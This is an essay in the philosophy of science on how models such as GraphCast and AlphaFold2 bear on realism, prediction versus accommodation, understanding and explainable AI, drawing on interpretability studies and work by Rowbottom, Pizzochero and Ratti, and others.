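GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It converts the data from a grid of latitudes and longitudes to a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe. It stores 512 numbers at each point, updates them through 16 layers using the numbers at connected points, and converts the result back to the grid. Forecasters get a longer forecast by feeding each prediction back in as input.

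GraphCast's designers trained it on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, without programming in the laws of physics. In 2023 it beat the leading operational forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 targets, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026). Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can't Replace Humans—Yet* reports that it also correctly predicted Hurricane Lee's path that year, three days before the traditional models did. But ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, so GraphCast may have learned some physics from it indirectly.

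MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, looked for meaningful patterns in GraphCast's internal numbers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the 512 numbers at each point as a combination of a few "features" from a set of 4,096. One feature tracked tropical cyclones. It scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, where finding cyclones raises the score and false alarms lower it, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. When the researchers strengthened or weakened this feature, the predicted storm became stronger or weaker in a physically consistent way.

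They also found features that followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which isn't among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. They showed only a correlation for sea ice. Other features followed the layout of GraphCast's own mesh and often had nothing to do with the weather.

The cyclone result is better evidence of a quasi-representation than forecasting success alone, because it shows that a particular part of the model corresponds to cyclones and affects the forecast accordingly. Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that such models represent their targets as wholes and that there is no good reason to think their parts stand for parts of the target. The cyclone result counts against this view because it gives some reason to think so, at least for cyclones.

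It is harder to say which part is the quasi-representation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, studied 205 cyclones and found that information about a storm's position, intensity and pressure was spread over several features. When they trained five separate autoencoders on the same layer, they got different features each time, and the best match to cyclone positions scored between 0.345 and 0.512. The overall arrangement recurred, though. In GraphCast's deeper layers, the feature that best matched the cyclone's current position matched its position six hours later even better, as one would hope in a forecasting model.

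*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a no miracles argument to support the further claim that the features in a good explanation of a neural network are real. The five autoencoders are a reason for some caution about that claim, since each produced its own list of features. But an anti-realist can accept that GraphCast contains something corresponding to cyclones without relying on a no miracles argument, because cyclones are observable and the evidence comes from changing the model and observing the effects.

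### Prediction or accommodation?

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, object that AI models rarely achieve the kind of success the argument needs. Philosophers say that a theory *accommodates* evidence if someone built it to fit that evidence, and *predicts* evidence if it fits without having been built to do so. Many think that prediction supports a theory more strongly. For example, general relativity's success with the bending of starlight would have been less impressive if Einstein had adjusted the theory to get the right answer.

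Pizzochero and Ratti argue that a correct output on an input outside the training data isn't necessarily a prediction, because training selects a model to fit patterns rather than individual inputs. If a new input contains only patterns from the training data, they count a correct output as pure accommodation. If it also contains some new patterns, the output is a mixture of accommodation and prediction. If it contained none of the old patterns, a correct output would be luck.

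They illustrate this with a neural network that detects breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. They trained it on images from one Dutch hospital, then tested it on other images from that hospital and on 34,904 from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. They measured the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen cancerous image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The network's was 0.98 on images from the first hospital and 0.94 on images from the second.

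We can't tell from the result within the hospital whether the network had learned only about cancer or also about how one laboratory stains slides. The result across hospitals is better evidence that it had found something the two sets of images share. So success on new data isn't enough to show that a model quasi-represents its intended target. This is a serious problem for anyone whose no miracles argument counts every correct output on an unseen input as a success.

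Pizzochero and Ratti also try to measure how predictive each output is. Their prediction score is the average distance between an input and its *k* nearest training inputs, divided by √2 so that it runs from 0 to 1. They measure the distance in the network's internal space, where inputs that the network treats alike lie close together. A score of 0 means pure accommodation and 1 means pure prediction.

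For correct answers on the second hospital's images, the median score was 0.11 with *k* = 10, and the highest was 0.36. For wrong answers, the median was 0.19. Among the correct answers, the network was much less confident when the score was high. The authors conclude that successful outputs are mostly accommodation and that the more predictive outputs are the most likely to be wrong.

They then ran a similar test on ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters that Meta trained on data from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026, hid 15% of the amino acids in each and had the model fill them in. The median score for the 5,583 correct answers was 0.17, again with *k* = 10. They compared the proteins with only a sample of 10,000 training sequences, so scores against the full training set would be the same or lower.

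### Does the score support the objection?

The low scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the distances between inputs are measured after the network has processed them. A network that had learned to recognise cancer and ignore staining would place a cancerous image from any hospital near the cancerous images from its training, so the image would get a low score however strange its colours were. A defender of quasi-representations would also expect this result from a network that had found the right pattern.

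The hospital data fit this reading. Correct answers on new images from the training hospital had median scores of 0.10 to 0.18, depending on *k*, and those from the other hospital had 0.10 to 0.19. Pizzochero and Ratti take the similarity as further support for accommodation. But by their own account, the training hospital's images come close to pure accommodation and the other hospital's are a mixture, yet the two sets of scores are nearly the same. Scores like 0.11 are also hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the score for a photograph of a cat.

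Another weakness of the protein test is that it gives each protein a single score, so an easy gap and a hard gap in the same protein get the same score. The test therefore can't show whether the model filled in the hard gaps by relying on familiar patterns.

Pizzochero and Ratti consider whether their account would make general relativity's predictions count as accommodations too, since Einstein also had data containing gravitational patterns. They say it wouldn't, because he chose the theory partly on principles that didn't come from the data, whereas the constraints on AI models are generic. That fairly describes many networks, but AlphaFold2's designers built geometry and knowledge about evolution into the model. By the same reasoning, some of its successes should count as partly predictive.

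They reply to Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel with a dilemma. If empirical success requires pure predictions, AI models almost never succeed, so it is false that accurate models usually do. If success on unfamiliar inputs is enough, that success is mostly accommodation, and training explains it without any miracle.

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel don't need the strict reading. They assume only that success on the training data doesn't count by itself, as Pizzochero and Ratti themselves report. On the looser reading, the appeal to training is open to the reply from 2024. Training explains why the network contains certain patterns, but the network succeeds at the second hospital because some of those patterns hold there too. Pizzochero and Ratti say much the same. They think success on shifted data should raise our confidence that a model has found the real patterns in its target, and they consider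 quasi-representations close to what they mean by real patterns.

So their dispute with Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel is more about whether the contents of successful models support realism than about what those contents are. The hospital experiment is still a good reason to demand that models succeed under changed conditions, regardless of their prediction scores. For GraphCast, a comparable test would be predicting a storm more extreme than any in its training data. MacMillan and Ouellette note that other researchers have argued AI weather models can fail on such extremes.

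## What is an opaque model that predicts well worth to a cognitive instrumentalist?

An opaque model that predicts observable things well is a scientific advance by the standards of *The Instrument of Science*, even if it doesn't improve anyone's understanding. This verdict is an inference from the book. Rowbottom doesn't apply the book's standards to AI models in his papers on AI, so he hasn't endorsed the verdict or the comparisons between models that it leads to.

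Rowbottom ties theoretical progress to "more predictive power or understanding" concerning observable things, so more predictive power can be enough without more understanding. He also counts Lagrangian mechanics as theoretical progress although it didn't change Newton's laws, so he doesn't reserve the term for new claims about the world. This weakens the objection that a trained network is a piece of engineering and not theoretical progress, but it is less clear whether he would extend the term to a network in which nobody can point to a theory.

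### Prediction without understanding

Rowbottom's simple pendulum formula is easier both to calculate with and to follow than the truer equations. An opaque model can be easy to calculate with but hard to follow. Suppose a weather service must choose between an opaque model that predicts storms a day earlier and a simpler one that its forecasters can follow. The book's examples don't show which would be the greater advance. The chemists in Rowbottom's story gain both prediction and understanding, and when he retells it with prediction alone, he compares prediction with truth rather than with understanding.

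So the view seems to offer no way to weigh prediction against explanation. Rowbottom later claims that the standards of progress are ultimately subjective, so he would probably say that the right balance depends on what people care about. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, similarly say of scientific ideas in general that in some contexts it is better to accept one that predicts more and explains less, and in others the reverse.

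Without understanding, people lose mainly the ability to work things out for themselves. Anyone who understands the pendulum formula knows what quadrupling the length will do, but someone with an opaque model has to run it again for every new case. In an interview quoted by Crooked Timber (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao made a related complaint about AI and mathematical problems, comparing AI tools to a helicopter that drops people at their destination, so that they miss the benefits of the journey. But people lose this ability only if the opaque model replaces something they could follow, and meteorologists who start using GraphCast still know their physics.

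### A forecast, a protein and a formula

GraphCast is the easiest case because people can feel wind and see rain, so its successes count directly as predictive power about observable things. It does less for understanding, because nobody can follow how it computes tomorrow's weather from today's. But a forecaster can change the starting conditions, run the model again and see how the predicted storm changes. Enough of these trials might give someone a rough grasp of how storms depend on earlier conditions, even though the network stayed opaque.

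AlphaFold2's worth is harder to establish because it predicts the positions of atoms, which are unobservable. A cognitive instrumentalist can't count accuracy about those positions as a success in itself, so the model's worth has to come from observable results of using its predictions, such as whether a resulting drug brings down a fever.

Those results can come long after the prediction. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, observes that scientists mostly use AlphaFold's predictions in further modelling without testing them. In drug discovery, for instance, the experiments come much later, after chemists have made many other choices, so it is difficult to tell how much of a drug's success is due to the predicted structure.

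In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, the economists Mohnen and Gans (2026) used data on 530,495 proteins to measure a more immediate effect, on what biologists study. Where AlphaFold2 gave usable predictions for a whole protein, researchers deposited 41% more experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive. Follow-up deposits on proteins already studied rose by 64%. Mohnen and Gans conclude that AlphaFold2 increased experimental work but steered it towards proteins closer to existing knowledge.

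Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, seem to disagree. A blog post by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project quotes them as finding that research on unsolved proteins rose by 23% to 32% relative to solved ones. The two findings may be compatible, since research on a protein doesn't always end in a deposited structure.

A cognitive instrumentalist should be cautious about both figures. A deposited structure describes where the atoms are, so a rise in deposits improves prediction or understanding of observable things only when somebody uses the structures to make a better medicine or detergent.

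AlphaFold2 can still be worth having before then, as a guide to what to try. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues quote biologists who call its predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses", and they offer a way to work out when a hypothesis is worth pursuing. In simplified notation,

worth of pursuit = V₁P₁ + V₂P₂ + V₃P₃ − C

where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the chances that scientists will end up accepting the hypothesis, rejecting it or remaining undecided, the Vs are the values of those outcomes, and C is the expected cost in time, money and other resources.

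Suppose a laboratory values accepting a structure at 10, rejecting it at 4 and remaining undecided at 0. If the chances of these outcomes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the project's cost is 4, its worth is −0.8, so it isn't worth starting. If AlphaFold2 supplies a more plausible structure, changing the chances to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and cuts the cost to 3, the worth rises to 3.2. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues leave the values of the outcomes open, so a cognitive instrumentalist could set them by what a structure would let people predict or understand about observable things. Nobody would have to believe the structure is correct to use it.

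AlphaFold2 does little for understanding, at least directly. *Exploring AlphaFold's knowledge of energy landscapes*, an article in Chemistry World, points out that AlphaFold2 sidestepped the question of how proteins fold. It uses learned correlations between sequences and shapes, without retracing the steps by which a chain reaches its final form. An account of those steps would also be about unobservable things, but on Rowbottom's view it might still help someone understand something visible, such as why egg white sets when heated.

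An explicit formula proposed by an AI system could provide both predictions and understanding. If a system produced Newton's law of gravity from the visible movements of the planets, people could use it to predict where the planets will be, and could also see that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the pull to a quarter. Researchers have published papers in which AI rediscovers Newtonian laws from data. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, say that these papers have had little impact on astronomy, which depends far more on new observations than on deriving fundamental equations.

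The book's standards would lead one to expect little impact from a rediscovered law, since it gives astronomers no new predictions or understanding. The papers may still be progress in AI. A *new* formula that people could follow would probably be the most valuable of the three products to a cognitive instrumentalist, provided it predicted something as useful to know as the weather.

### Does machine learning favour anti-realism?

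A formula is an advantage only if it is short enough to grasp. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, imagine that Newton couldn't work out the law of gravity but had machine learning and the astronomical data. They think he might have got a set of numerical relationships that took hundreds of pages to print. The machine could have used them to predict the planets' motions, but Newton could not have understood them.

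Hooker and Hooker, a statistician and a philosopher, call the outputs of such systems "naked predictions", meaning numbers with no account of what exists or how it behaves. They argue that if naked predictions can do everything scientists want from theories, then scientists don't need theories and realists have nothing left to believe, so machine learning favours anti-realism.

Hooker and Hooker then look for something that theories do better than learned models. One candidate is that Newton's law carries over to any other solar system. But a defender of naked prediction can reply that anyone using the law needs only the relevant inputs and outputs. They also consider systems that suddenly behave in a new way after a tiny change. Computers round numbers, so a learned model might miss the tiny change, although they don't regard this argument as final. In the end they defend realism by arguing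 that people value knowing what the world is made of for its own sake.

Rowbottom's view allows another answer, though he doesn't give it to Hooker and Hooker. The short law is better than the hundreds of pages because people can grasp it, even if it is no closer to the truth about anything unobservable. The cognitive instrumentalist can therefore agree that scientists want more than prediction without agreeing that they need realism to get it.

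On this answer, whether a model provides understanding depends on who uses it. Hooker and Hooker ask about a Martian who is comfortable with the long version. On Rowbottom's account, the Martian would presumably understand the planets through it, though we wouldn't. That seems acceptable, since a page of algebra already helps some people and not others.

Naked prediction is a weak argument against realism. Being able to predict without a theory doesn't show that scientists' theories are false, and a realist who accepts the no miracles argument for AI will deny that the predictions are as free of theory as they look. Naked prediction better supports the conclusion that prediction alone can no longer be the reason to want theories, which is a problem for older kinds of instrumentalism as much as for realism.

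### Skill, understanding and illusion

Using an opaque model well may be a kind of understanding. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, the philosopher Michael Stuart says that people have "pragmatic understanding" of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for their goals, and deserve credit for gaining those skills. Like most philosophers of AI, he thinks current AI systems aren't responsible for what they do. So they can't deserve credit, and AlphaFold has no pragmatic understanding of proteins. But a laboratory that uses AlphaFold can have some, because its members have learned to use the model to do things with proteins that they couldn't do before.

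Scientists often value AI in this way. For *Learning Curves in Orbit*, a chapter for a book that Rowbottom is co-editing, Stuart and Winters interviewed 25 people in space research. The interviewees were mainly concerned with whether AI could help them solve specific problems and extend their abilities. Stuart and Winters propose that scientific progress is the improvement of scientific abilities. Twenty of the 25 worked for one large organisation, so the interviews are better evidence about that organisation than about scientists in general.

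A forecaster could be very good at using GraphCast, and know from experience when to trust it, without seeing how any of the variables relate. That skill isn't what Rowbottom means by understanding. Stuart doesn't claim otherwise, and treats pragmatic understanding as something that can support explanatory understanding. The danger is that people will mistake one for the other, which may be how the illusion of explanatory depth arises.

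Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that AI could give scientists "illusions of understanding". Curtis-Trudel and colleagues take this to mean that scientists may overestimate how much they can explain. They add their own warning about "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which scientists overrate an idea because AI has made it quick and easy to work on.

Rowbottom doesn't think understanding has to be true, but he can still call some of it an illusion. His account also requires that a person grasp the explanation and that the explanation be right about observable things. Suppose a meteorologist is sure she understands why GraphCast's storms strengthen. A colleague can ask her how the forecast would change if the air started out drier. If she has no idea, she only felt that she grasped the explanation. If she answers confidently and the next run contradicts her, her explanation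 is wrong about something observable. Neither test requires anyone to know the truth about unobservable things.

The tests fail when someone has an account that is easy to grasp and right about everything observable but wrong about the unobservable. Rowbottom has to count this as understanding, as he does with Bohr's orbits. Realists disagree, and AI adds nothing new to that dispute.

AI does make another weakness more serious. Scientists can check a story only against the cases they have, so a story that fits all of them may fail on the next one. They might then have to say that they never understood, or that they understood until the new case arrived. Rowbottom could avoid that choice by restricting understanding to a range of circumstances, as with the small-angle pendulum formula, which is known to be unreliable for large swings. With an opaque model, scientists may not know where the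 range ends.

### Evidence that nobody has thought about

Evidence, unlike understanding, may not have to belong to anyone. In *Evidence, computation and AI: why evidence is not just in the head* (2023), Rowbottom, Curtis-Trudel and Peden explore the view that scientific evidence can go beyond what scientists have ever thought about, or could think about. They consider automated systems that gather data, especially AI systems that make predictions or generate new theories, and use AlphaFold2 as their case study.

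AlphaFold provides an example that isn't theirs. Its developers have released more than 200 million predicted structures. At one second each, looking at them all would take someone over six years without sleep. Suppose a pattern across the whole set would support one theory of protein evolution over another. If evidence must be in someone's head, the pattern supports neither theory until somebody notices it. If not, it already supports the first theory, and a program could use it to choose between the theories without anyone noticing it.

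The second answer fits better with the view that the probability of the evidence given a theory is an objective relation between the two, which doesn't depend on anyone having considered them. If the probability is instead a scientist's degree of belief, it is hard to say what its value is for evidence the scientist has never considered.

In *Can generative AI produce novel evidence*, Khosrowi and Finn ask whether AI systems can produce evidence or only hypotheses, which themselves need evidence. A predicted protein structure looks like a hypothesis about that protein. But a good track record can make a prediction a reason for belief, just as a reliable forecast of rain is a reason to take an umbrella. For a cognitive instrumentalist, the track record would have to be about observable things, which again makes GraphCast's outputs easier to accept as evidence than AlphaFold2's.

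If Rowbottom and his co-authors are right, a science that relies on AI could keep accumulating evidence and predictions that no person has looked at, but it would gain understanding, in Rowbottom's sense, only when a person grasped something.

### What should explainable AI look for?

Explainable AI is a set of methods for making the workings or outputs of opaque models intelligible to people. In their 2024 paper, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel concluded that if the no miracles argument for AI works, an explainable AI method used in science should uncover the representations the model actually uses. They noted that not every method can do this. They also thought that grasping those representations could lead to an understanding of the model's subject. They said this would suit people who believe that understanding requires truth, a belief Rowbottom doesn't share.

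*Explaining AI's successes* returns to explainable AI, again on the condition that Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel's argument is sound. The new argument is only about quasi-representations, so the equivalent requirement would presumably be to find the parts of GraphCast that correspond to the weather, whether or not those parts are about the weather.

Many methods fall short of either requirement. Zerilli says in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that explainable AI has had to put readability ahead of completeness, so its explanations often aren't faithful to how the network computes its predictions. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* similarly warns that many attempts to interpret networks assume more about what the networks represent than anyone has established, and can lead to unjustified beliefs about how reliable the networks are.

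It isn't obvious that a cognitive instrumentalist should mind if an explanation of a network is unfaithful. If Bohr's orbits can help someone understand the light hydrogen emits without being real, a simple but false explanation of a network could help someone understand its outputs. Rowbottom also rejects the no miracles argument, so he doesn't have to accept the requirement he and his co-authors derived from it, and he needs some other reason to want faithful explanations.

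The most practical reason to understand how a network works is to know where its predictions will fail. A false account of how it works can fit its outputs on familiar inputs and go wrong on unfamiliar ones, where people most need the account. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explaining a network piece by piece doesn't show how the trained system works as a whole, which people need to know for purposes such as safety. An instrumentalist can want this knowledge without being a realist about electrons. Engineers can print and change the numbers inside a network, so an instrumentalist has much less reason to doubt claims about those numbers than claims about electrons.

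People can get some warning of a mistake without looking for an explanation. For example, the prediction score that Pizzochero and Ratti used in their cancer experiment tended to be higher for mistakes. But this warning is crude, because with *k* = 10, an alarm set at 0.21 would go off for one correct answer in ten and still miss at least half the mistakes.

Testing the network at more hospitals would also reveal failures, but only in conditions that somebody thought to test. Rowbottom's argument about missing experiments applies here. If researchers found that the network relied partly on the colour of the stain, they would know to expect failures at a hospital that uses another stain, even if nobody had thought to test one.
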